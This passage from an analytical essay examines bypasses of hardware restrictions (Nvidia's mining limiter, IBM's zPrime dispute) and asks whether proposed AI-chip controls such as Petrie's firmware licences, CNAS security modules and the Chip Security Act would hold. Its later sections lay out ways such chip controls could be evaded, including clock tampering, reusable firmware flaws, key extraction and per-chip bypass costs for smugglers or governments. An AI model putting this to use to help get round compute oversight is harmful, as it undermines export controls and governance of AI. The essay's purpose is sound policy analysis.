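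Competitors soon removed that advantage. 2Miners' *Ethereum Difficulty Bomb* lists NBMiner, Gminer and T-Rex as offering a full unlock in May too, and credits NBMiner with being first. This rivalry probably sped up the attacks on the limiter, since a company that waited risked losing customers, but it also left each company less time to earn back its costs.

Bypasses that needed hardware were at a disadvantage. ForkLog reports that in March 2022, custom cards that used a mobile processor to get around the limiter appeared on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Someone had to build each card, so *c* was substantial. Two months later, free software bypassed the limiter on ordinary cards.

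### Did the limiter help gamers?

When Nvidia extended the limiter in May 2021, Wuebbling said it would help get more GeForce cards to gamers at better prices. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* reports that over 80% of the RTX 30 generation GeForce chips it shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021 had the limiter. By the following February, nearly all of the desktop chips it shipped in that generation had it, according to the *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

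The 80% figure does not show that most cards were going to gamers, although TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it to suggest that they were. Miners could buy limited cards too, and by August 2021 they could recover part of the lost speed. Nvidia reported "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its chips.

Sales of Nvidia's mining cards did not keep growing as limited GeForce cards replaced unlimited ones, as they should have if the limiter had pushed miners towards the mining cards. They rose from $155 million in the quarter to early May 2021 to $266 million in the next, but Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* shows that the company had expected $400 million. Sales then fell to $105 million and $24 million in the next two quarters. The year's total was $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion for Nvidia's gaming revenue.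 Xing estimates that Nvidia sold between 460,000 and 640,000 mining cards that year, based on approximate prices and a guess at how sales divided among the models.

The partial bypasses may have contributed to the fall, since they made limited GeForce cards more attractive to miners. Miners also knew that Ethereum planned to abandon mining, which made any new equipment a worse investment, especially a card they could not resell to gamers.

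Price differences between limited and unlimited cards are better evidence that miners cared about the limiter. TechSpot found that the average eBay price of the RTX 3060 Ti fell 6% in August 2021, even though the price of Ethereum had jumped. The drop was apparently due to the arrival of limited cards. Notebookcheck reported in May 2022 that unlimited cards often sold at a premium.

The premium may not have been large. On the HardForum message board, apparently in early 2022, legcramp and another user discussed a price gap of about $100 on the RTX 3060 Ti ($800 versus $900) and none on the RTX 3080. These are casual observations, but they fit a market in which free software already recovered much of the lost speed and mining was near its end.

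A premium on unlimited cards does not mean that gamers paid less than they would have without the limiter. Mujtaba thought miners avoided limited cards at first, but noted that those cards were also scarce and very expensive. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reports that graphics card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022. Mining income was falling over the same months, so the drop in prices is weak evidence of the limiter's effect.

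Wilson's study comes closest to a proper test. Wilson collected daily resale prices for four RTX 30 models from June to September 2021 and compared them with the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Wilson reasoned that a card's price should follow ether if miners set it, but not if gamers do. A 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a 0.22% rise for the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson found no significant link for the RTX 3070 or 3090, which cost more per unit of hash rate.

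When Wilson extended the data to December, the link weakened to 0.15% for the RTX 3080 and disappeared for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson attributes this to the approaching end of Ethereum mining. The growing share of limited cards could also explain it, but Wilson did not separate limited cards from unlimited ones and used full-speed hash rates for both. Ether's movements explained less than 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price.

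No published study appears to have tested the limiter directly. A researcher could compare resale prices for the two versions of the same model before and after each bypass. For now, the evidence supports at most the claim that the limiter made some cards less attractive to miners for a few months. It did not end the shortage. In the summer of 2021, when most new cards had the limiter, the RTX 3080 resold for an average of $1,661, against a launch price of $699.

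### IBM and zPrime

IBM restricted workloads on its mainframes, the large and much more expensive computers that banks and other big organisations use to process transactions. It charged customers for software according to how much work they ran on the machine's central processors. It also sold specialty processors for newer kinds of work, such as Linux and Java programs, and did not charge the same software fees for work on those processors.

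The specialty processors also cost less to buy, at 10% or 20% of the price of a central processor, and differed from it only in their microcode, according to a critic of IBM quoted in Silicon UK's *IBM Tries To Stall Neon's zPrime Mainframe Booster*. A central processor could cost $700,000, so a specialty processor would have cost between $70,000 and $140,000.

IBM charged different prices for similar hardware depending on what the customer used it for. It had to compete for Linux and Java work, which customers could run on other companies' computers, but customers had nowhere else to run their older mainframe programs. *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* (Vanderford, 2011) reports Neon's claim that IBM introduced the lower price because competitors threatened its market share.

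Neon Enterprise Software of Austin, Texas, released zPrime in June 2009 to move ordinary mainframe work onto the specialty processors. Neon advertised savings of at least 20% of a customer's annual mainframe hardware and software costs (Taft, 2011, *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM*). The Register (2010) noted that customers did not have to change their applications or IBM's system software. The weak point was therefore probably how the mainframe decided which work was eligible for the cheap processors.

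*Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* (Burt, 2010) reports that more than 50 mainframe customers showed interest in zPrime and some tested it. But Neon said IBM was warning customers that zPrime was illegal and could affect their licences and prices. Its complaint alleged at least nine such warnings and named Federal Express and Experian among the companies that had backed out because of them. IBM replied that its contracts governed what customers could run on the specialty processors. Neon denied this.

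Neon sued IBM for unfair competition in December 2009. IBM countersued the next month for copyright infringement and circumvention of its technical protections, and compared Neon to a technician who rigs cable boxes to receive channels without paying, according to Courthouse News. Database Journal's *Run IMS Workloads on zIIPs and zAAPs for $1 from NEON zPrime* (2010) reported that by summer 2010 Neon was offering one version of zPrime for $1. The offer removed most of the purchase cost, but customers were more worried about IBM than about Neon's prices.

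Before trial, IBM dropped its copyright and circumvention claims and kept its claim for breach of contract. Neon had signed an IBM agreement that prohibited reverse assembly, which means turning a finished program back into readable instructions. Neon argued that federal law permitted reverse assembly. On 24 May 2011, in *Neon Enterprise Software, LLC v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected the argument. The judge wrote that federal exceptions to copyright and circumvention law were defences against claims under those laws and did not release Neon from its promise.

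The next day the court heard IBM's complaint that Neon had destroyed or hidden evidence. According to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2011), the filings discussed evidence that Neon employees had admitted to reverse-assembling IBM's code, hiding the evidence and lying about it under oath. The companies settled before the judge ruled on the complaint.

Under the settlement of 31 May, Neon withdrew zPrime, ended its customers' licences and agreed to give IBM the source code. Neither company paid the other. However, Compass Lexecon, whose economists had worked for IBM, reports in *IBM and Neon Enterprises Settlement* (2011) that Neon had to pass on any further licence income from zPrime to IBM.

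Neon and IBM wrote the injunction themselves, and the court entered it the same day. Neon stated in its press release that the court had "ruled" that customers could run only IBM-authorised work on the specialty processors. No court decided in a contested proceeding whether zPrime broke the law on circumvention, so the case is a weak legal precedent. It is much better evidence of how a vendor can make a bypass too risky to use.

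### Why zPrime's customers had so much to lose

Savings on mainframes were large enough to repay almost any *F*, so the obstacle was *L*. If 50 customers each spent $20 million a year and zPrime saved them 20%, the total saving would be $200 million a year.

Suppose one of those customers hopes to save $4 million. IBM has the right to audit the customer's licences and deals regularly with its staff, so assume a 90% chance that IBM finds out. If it does, IBM demands the $4 million in unpaid fees and withdraws discounts worth another $2 million. The expected loss is $5.4 million, which is more than the saving, so the customer is better off without zPrime. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, the expected loss would be $600,000 and the customer would have good reason to use zPrime.

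Less than two months after the settlement, IBM asked the court to let it use the lawsuit's documents against zPrime's users. Courthouse News reports that the judge allowed IBM employees to see Neon's customer list so that IBM could collect charges it said those users still owed.

Mainframe customers also could not easily leave IBM, as Neon complained. Their most important programs ran on IBM's machines, so they had to consider their next contract as well as any lawsuit. By contrast, there were a great many miners, most had bought their cards from a shop, and they paid Nvidia nothing afterwards. Nvidia would have had to find them one by one to recover a small sum from each, and there is no public sign that it sued miners or NiceHash over the limiter.

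The maker of a bypass is easier to find than its users. This was true of Neon and later of its owner, John Moores. Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025) describes how another of Moores's companies, LzLabs, launched software in 2016 that ran mainframe programs on other computers. A related company, Winsopia, had licensed IBM's software in 2013 and studied it for LzLabs. Winsopia refused an audit in 2020, and IBM sued in England.

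The High Court found that Winsopia had broken its licence and that LzLabs and Moores had induced it to do so. It ordered the three to pay £20 million towards IBM's legal costs and has yet to set damages. It also banned sales of the software, but suspended the ban pending any appeal. Unlike the Texas ruling, English law overrides some contract terms that forbid customers to study software, but the judge read that protection narrowly and still ruled for IBM.

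### Nvidia's data-centre clause

At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed its driver licence to ban the use of GeForce cards in data centres. The buyer owns the card but only licenses the driver, and without the driver the card is of little use for computing. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers from using GeForce cards for non-commercial work on a smaller scale.

*L* varies greatly among the users this clause covers. Nvidia has no practical way to find a student with four cards, and little reason to look. A cloud company that advertises GeForce cards for rent makes its breach public. If it also needs Nvidia's data-centre chips, a dispute with Nvidia could cost it more than a court would award. The clause therefore works best against large, visible companies, which are also the customers most able to pay for data-centre cards.

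For a customer willing to ignore the clause, *F* and *c* are close to zero. Only *L* is a deterrent, so the clause does not deter a buyer whom Nvidia cannot find or sue.

### Section 1201 and its repair exemptions

US law can also penalise a bypass when there is no contract. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits making or selling tools for that purpose. A device's firmware and drivers are copyrighted works, so manufacturers have tried to use the law to protect their hardware.

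US courts have not always let manufacturers use section 1201 to stop a bypass. In 2004 one appeals court rejected Lexmark's section 1201 claim against a maker of chips for replacement printer cartridges, and another rejected a similar claim over remote controls for garage doors. The garage-door ruling required some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. But in 2010 the appeals court for the western states, including Nvidia's home state of California, decided that the ban on circumventing access controls applies even without such a connection.

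It is therefore uncertain whether section 1201 covered the mining bypasses. Decrypting Nvidia's firmware to copy or change it would come close to what the law describes. The law would be much harder to apply to a mining program that only varied its own memory use to avoid detection, since the program gave access to no copyrighted work that the card's owner could not already run.

Where the law does apply, the penalties are large compared with the gain from unlocking a graphics card. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device sold for the purpose, and deliberate violations for profit can be crimes. Even the $200 minimum exceeds the $145 that a full bypass earned on an RTX 3080 Ti. If the vendor had a 10% chance of winning $200 per card, *L* would rise by $20 with every card, and the number of cards needed to repay $1 million would rise from 6,900 to about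 8,000. If the chance were above roughly 73%, the bypass would never pay for itself, however many cards used it.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from the ban. Exemptions for repair began with vehicles, including tractors, in 2015. The Librarian extended them to phones and home appliances in 2018 and to consumer devices more generally in 2021. In 2024 the Librarian added equipment for preparing food in shops and restaurants but turned down a broader request covering commercial and industrial machines.

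These exemptions would seldom protect someone removing a workload restriction. For consumer devices, repair means restoring the device to its original specification, and a limited graphics card already meets its specification when it mines slowly. The exemptions also cover the act of circumvention but not the sale of tools, so an owner may be allowed to bypass a restriction even though nobody is allowed to sell the tools for it. An exception in copyright law also does not release anyone from a contract, as Neon found.

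### When the vendor cannot sue

Suppose a company owns 5,000 restricted cards, and removing the restriction would be worth $500 per card and cost $50. The bypass would bring in $2.25 million after the per-card cost. If the first break costs $1 million, the company would make $1.25 million before any legal loss. Now suppose it has a 25% chance of losing $10 million in lawsuits and cancelled supplies. *L* is then $2.5 million, which is more than the company would make, so it leaves the restriction alone. It would need almost 7,800 cards to break even.

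A company in a country whose courts will not enforce the vendor's claims can leave out *L*. It then breaks even at just over 2,200 cards, so a company with 5,000 goes ahead with the bypass.

If export controls already prevent the vendor from supplying this company, the other terms change too. The company has no vendor support to lose, so *c* is lower. It also cannot buy the unrestricted product from the vendor, so *g* may be as high as the black-market price of a better chip. Xing's work on the CMP 170HX shows why restricted hardware attracts such buyers. One of its stated aims was to find out whether discarded mining cards could ease the shortage of computing power that US export controls had caused in China. Xing published the work openly and under a real name.

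Being abroad does not by itself reduce *L* to zero. LzLabs was not an American company, but a related company in Britain had signed a contract with IBM, and an English court was willing to enforce it. A Chinese company with American customers, or one that hopes to buy from Nvidia again, also has something to lose.

For a buyer with no such ties, *F* and *c* are the only obstacles. A government that wanted the hardware could pay *F* itself, without expecting fees or a profit, and share the result with every company in the country. A reusable bypass would then cost those companies almost nothing, but a per-device bypass would still deter any company for which *c* was higher than *g*.

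## Whether the commercial record applies to AI chips

Several proposals for AI chips target buyers whom a vendor cannot sue. US export rules restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, but cannot alone stop anyone from using a chip already smuggled there. Under these proposals, the chip itself would block use without permission or beyond a permitted amount.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version in detail. A regulator would issue on-chip licences. Each would be a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip and a licence number. The chip's firmware would use them like this:

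1. When the chip starts, or when its previous allowance runs out, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence.

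Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

The record of used licences is hard to protect. An owner who could restore an earlier copy of the chip's memory could use one licence repeatedly. Petrie therefore suggests keeping the record in spare eFuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of those. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, six-day licences would exhaust them in 600 days. Frequent restarts would exhaust them sooner, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but would also let a stolen chip run for longer. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new request, containing a random number, every time it starts.

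Petrie thought chip makers could add this design to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. Nvidia's description of the H100 mentions rollback protection, which implies that the chip has some secure permanent memory, but Petrie could not tell how much of it was free.

CNAS proposes putting the check in a separate security module on the chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was outdated or it lacked a current licence. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to protect such a module adequately against tampering.

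An even more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place a secure processor beside the AI chip to monitor its work and its traffic with other chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure around them, it would disable the chip. The rules would be in software, so governments could agree on new ones after the chips were installed.

### The nearest precedents

A chip designed to recognise AI training would resemble Nvidia's mining limiter. Training would be harder to recognise than mining, because Ethereum miners had to run one fixed algorithm, whereas AI developers can rewrite their training programs as they like.

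A chip that counts its work is more like Intel On Demand, whose signed licences are also each tied to one processor. But On Demand never stopped a processor for using up an allowance, and there is apparently no commercial precedent for doing so when the owner has a strong reason to keep using it.

| Proposal | What stops the work | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that recognises training | A detector | Lite Hash Rate | Developers can change the forbidden program |
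| Petrie's firmware licence | An exhausted allowance | Intel On Demand | The licence runs out |
| CNAS security module | An outdated licence or outdated firmware | On Demand, with the RTX 3060's version checks | Owners must keep updating |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever rule is loaded | The Xbox One's protection against its owner | Rules can cover groups of chips |

### Why counting does not reveal scale

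Petrie's licence is meant to switch chips on or off according to who owns them. It would be much less useful for stopping a training run above a certain size, because the size of a run depends on what thousands of chips do together.

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size on 20,000 chips requires 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip, which takes 145 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. But a chip that spends those 145 days answering chatbot queries at the same rate, or training hundreds of small models one after another, reaches the same count.

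Using more chips makes the run even harder to spot from any one of them:

| Chips in the run | Operations per chip | Days at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 579 |
| 20,000 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 145 |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 29 |

A cap of 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip would therefore interrupt an ordinary customer every month but would still let an operator with 100,000 chips finish the run.

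The regulator could instead count the licences each company requests. Under Petrie's example licence, the run on 20,000 chips would need 25 licences per chip, or 500,000 licences, and a regulator would notice a request that large. But a cloud company that rents 20,000 chips to thousands of customers would request just as many. To tell the two apart, the regulator would need to know what the chips were doing, which again requires recognising workloads. The regulator could also limit scale more directly by capping the speed at which chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on that traffic.

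A count can enforce a rule about who may use a chip and for how long, but enforcing a rule about the size of a training run also requires some knowledge of which chips are working together and on what.

### The argument that AI chip limits would fail

The commercial record suggests a simple argument against all these designs:

1. Restrictions of this kind fell when users had reason to break them.
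2. People who want to do forbidden AI training have more reason to break a restriction than miners or gamers did, and more means.
3. AI chips would rely on the same parts: signed firmware, fuses, rollback protection and attestation.
4. The restrictions on AI chips would therefore fall too.

The argument deserves to be taken seriously as a forecast, but it is not a proof even if its premises are true, because designers can use the same components to build a more secure limit than earlier ones. How much the argument should worry a regulator depends on how far each premise holds.

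### Did restrictions fall whenever users wanted them to?

Commercial firmware limits have mostly failed when users were motivated to bypass them. Nvidia's mining limiter and the locks on Rigol oscilloscopes and the Nintendo Switch were all bypassed within a few years. The Xbox One is the main exception.

These are famous cases, though, and a broken lock is more likely to become famous than one that holds. If 30 of 100 locks were eventually broken, and the press covered all 30 but only 5 of the other 70, a reader would see 30 failures in 35 cases. The reader would conclude that 86% of locks fail, when the true figure is 30%.

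That correction helps the proposals less than it seems to, because many survivors, like Intel On Demand, may never have been worth attacking. If only 20 of the 70 survivors faced a serious attack, the failure rate among locks under attack is 30 in 50, or 60%. Nobody has collected the real numbers. The premise is best read as saying that locks usually fell, at an unknown rate that is probably well above half for consumer products.

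Saying that a restriction "fell" also leaves out how long it lasted. A delay of about a year, like the one Nvidia got from its revised mining limiter, could be valuable for AI chips because newer chips soon overtake them. A chip that is useless for its first year loses much of its value to a smuggler's customer.

Delay is worth less when a single bypass does lasting harm. A miner who got around the limiter in 2022 mined a little more Ethereum until Ethereum mining ended that September. Someone who gets around a training limit once, for long enough to finish a run, has a model that can be copied and used indefinitely. A year's delay would therefore help a government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry, but it might not help one that wants to prevent anyone from ever training a particular kind of model.

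### Who would be attacking

The premise about motive and means groups together everyone who might want to break the limit. Petrie points out that most AI chips belong to large companies. These companies need the manufacturer's support, will want to buy the next generation of chips, and are easy to find, as IBM's mainframe customers were.

An on-chip licence would also give the regulator a quicker penalty than IBM had. If a company with 20,000 chips were caught tampering, the regulator could stop issuing licences for all of them, and any that the company had not yet altered would halt within days. At $30,000 each, the 20,000 chips would be worth $600 million. The company could delay the halt by saving up unused licences. Petrie's remedy is to issue new licences only after remote attestation shows that the chips have used the old ones.

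Smugglers and foreign governments have much less to lose. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

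The trade is large enough to supply large-scale AI training. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to the article *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At a rough guess of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be more than 60,000 chips, three times as many as in the example above. The charges have not been proven in court.

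For such buyers, the legal loss in the cost condition is close to zero, and a bypass that would be too expensive for someone trying to avoid paying for console games may be cheap. Suppose each $30,000 chip needs 10 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, and the work destroys one chip in 20. The bypass then costs $1,000 in labour and $1,500 in lost hardware per chip, which adds only about 8% to the chip's price. Treating 20,000 chips would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 technicians. A government could organise that, though a smuggling ring might find it difficult.

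Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the cloud company had an on-chip licence, the licence would not stop this, because the chip cannot identify who is renting it. But remote customers cannot open the chip, so a firmware limit is safer against them, provided that the cloud company is honest.

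The premise is right about governments and well-organised smugglers, and it is wrong about most of the companies that own AI chips today.

### The same parts, put together differently

Mining programs evaded the mining limiter's detector, but as far as anyone knows, the limiter's signatures never failed. A licence that counts clock cycles has no detector to evade, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build than the mining limiter. Petrie estimates that a working prototype would take perhaps three months and a sturdier version six.

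A chip maker could still repeat Nvidia's mistake with driver 470.05 by signing firmware that lacks the licence check. Rollback protection would then block that firmware only on chips that had raised their stored minimum version, so Petrie proposes that owners prove through remote attestation that their chips have done this. The module CNAS proposes would not run old firmware at all.

A regulator has more power to enforce updates than Nvidia had over gamers, who could refuse new drivers. If a chip stops every six days unless its owner gets a new licence, the regulator can refuse the licence until the owner installs the update. This works only until the owner finds a way to bypass the licence check, because the chip then runs without new licences.

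The same problem affects chips sold before any licensing scheme. Petrie suggests that the US could make installing the firmware a condition of easy approval for future purchases, or that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Either incentive would work on a cloud company, but not on someone who got their chips through a smuggler.

The consumer cases involved no inspections, because Nvidia could not realistically visit every gamer's home. For AI chips, Petrie proposes unannounced visits to check for tampering and missing chips, and CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open one leaves a permanent mark. Inspection suits large training runs because they need so many chips. If an owner has altered 10% of the chips and an inspector examines 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. If the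 owner has altered only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, but so few chips would contribute little to a run. These figures assume that the inspector can recognize an altered chip and is free to choose which chips to examine.

Petrie lists several weaknesses that counting introduces. An owner might tamper with the clock signal's wires so that the meter runs slow. Comparing several clocks would make this harder, as long as the chip loses its remaining allowance when they disagree. An owner might also disable whatever halts the chip, or find a way to use the chip that never triggers the comparison between meter and allowance, much as programs on the CMP 170HX avoided the throttled instruction. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences freely, so Petrie would have several regulators sign each one.

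AI chips would rely on the same parts as the commercial locks, but a counting design would drop the part that failed most often in the mining limiter and add protections that a consumer company cannot use. It is hard to say how much more likely this makes the limits to hold, since nobody has yet tested the combination against determined owners.

### One flaw for every chip

Soon after CNAS and RAND published their proposals, Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that a firmware flaw would undo the whole scheme, because an attack that works on one chip would work on every other chip with the same firmware. Neither counting nor attestation changes how far such a reusable bypass spreads.

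Rohlf thought the design should at least make the cost of an attack rise in proportion to the number of chips. For instance, each chip could derive its own secret key from tiny physical differences created in manufacturing. An attacker would then need custom equipment to extract the key from each chip. But unique keys would not help if the chips, like the Switch consoles, shared a flaw that let owners skip the check.

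Such a mechanism might be built on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of processors, but researchers have published many flaws in them. Rohlf also expected governments to try to steal the source code and to attack the engineers who write it. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security chip as a lock that has largely held. Rohlf replied that the stakes are too different for a comparison, because an adversary who wanted to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones.

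Rohlf therefore demands a "near perfect" implementation. That standard seems right for chips held by a hostile government, which needs to find only one serious flaw and can keep looking for years. AI models have also made the search easier. A lower standard may be enough for a licensed company under inspection, because the company would have to hide any bypass from its own staff, the inspectors and the manufacturer for the whole run.

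Petrie's licence check, like the Xbox One's start-up code, is short, and a short program is easier to get right than a long one. But in Petrie's design the check would be part of the chip's existing firmware, so a flaw elsewhere in that firmware might be enough for an attacker to disable it. CNAS's separate module would reduce this risk, but it would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

The people who propose these mechanisms do not say that they would withstand physical attack. Petrie writes that a firmware licence on today's chips would be vulnerable, and hopes only that the equipment would be expensive and the method unreliable across thousands of chips. The 8% estimate above shows that this hope is weak against a government, although it would be stronger if the method destroyed half the chips.

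CNAS bases its recommendations on whether chip owners mostly cooperate, cheat in secret or attack the chip openly. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution for chips exported to places where diversion is likely. Tamper-evident chips would follow, for owners who accept inspections, and fully tamper-proof chips would come later. To find flaws before adversaries do, CNAS proposes a public prize for breaking the security of current AI chips, and Petrie proposes a similar reward scheme. The results would be useful even if nobody succeeded, because they would provide a record of serious failed attempts, which Intel On Demand lacks.

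Even if the lock were perfect, an adversary could use chips without it. Rohlf notes that the scheme protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. Chips sold without the mechanism will keep working for years. China is also building its own chip industry, and signalled that it would start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

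The strength of the pessimistic argument therefore depends on the chip's design and its owner. The argument is strong against any chip that has to recognise training, and against any firmware limit on chips that a government keeps out of inspectors' reach. It is weak against a licence that only counts usage, on chips owned by companies that expect inspections and need to renew the licence. Buyers of smuggled chips are an intermediate case, which depends largely on whether the first successful bypass can be reused.

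### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

US lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips rather than limiting what they do. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips after export. A July 2025 version, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let them do so through inspections, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, or signals exchanged with a trusted server.

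The signals work by timing. A chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. An owner can delay the response but cannot make it arrive early, so a chip in Beijing cannot appear to be in Singapore unless someone has extracted its key and put it in a machine in Singapore. A chip that never goes online sends no response, so someone has to look for it in person.

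Nvidia's slogan against built-in controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids such things. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The Act would therefore not require Nvidia to build a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit one.

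The bill also leaves room for stronger measures later, at least in the versions its critics read. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, which could check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. If Congress passed both provisions, the government would have to study workload restrictions but could not demand them under this Act.

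Petrie's licence would violate the kill-switch clause, since a chip that halts without a licence has less functionality than one that does not. CNAS argues that licences need no secret monitoring and no insecure back door. That partly answers Nvidia's objection, reported by Taipei Times (2025), that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, because a published licensing scheme would not be secret. But the scheme would still let someone outside the data centre stop the chips inside it, and a thief who obtained that power could do great damage.

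Nvidia's objections are partly about principle, and there is little evidence that the technology is infeasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

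On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This is a form of reporting, and Nvidia did not suggest that the software would stop a chip found in the wrong country.

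China has treated even the possibility of such controls as a threat. Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia had to deny Chinese claims that its chips contained kill switches, while admitting that it can estimate a chip's location from the response time of its messages. A compulsory licence would confirm China's suspicion and give Chinese buyers who have a choice another reason to prefer domestic chips. Petrie hopes that licensing would instead gain Nvidia customers, because the US would let it sell licensed chips where it cannot sell unrestricted ones. Nvidia has already built a limited card for China, the RTX 5090D, but this doesn't show that such products satisfy either government for long.

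The Chip Security Act was still not law in mid-November 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), carried by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. In November, Newsroom America described the Act as still under consideration for the defence bill.

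Foster wants to go further than tracking. Reuters reported on his earlier plan for rules to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. In November he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. The bill would be much closer to Petrie's proposal than anything in the Chip Security Act, though it too would control who may use a chip and not how large a model they train.
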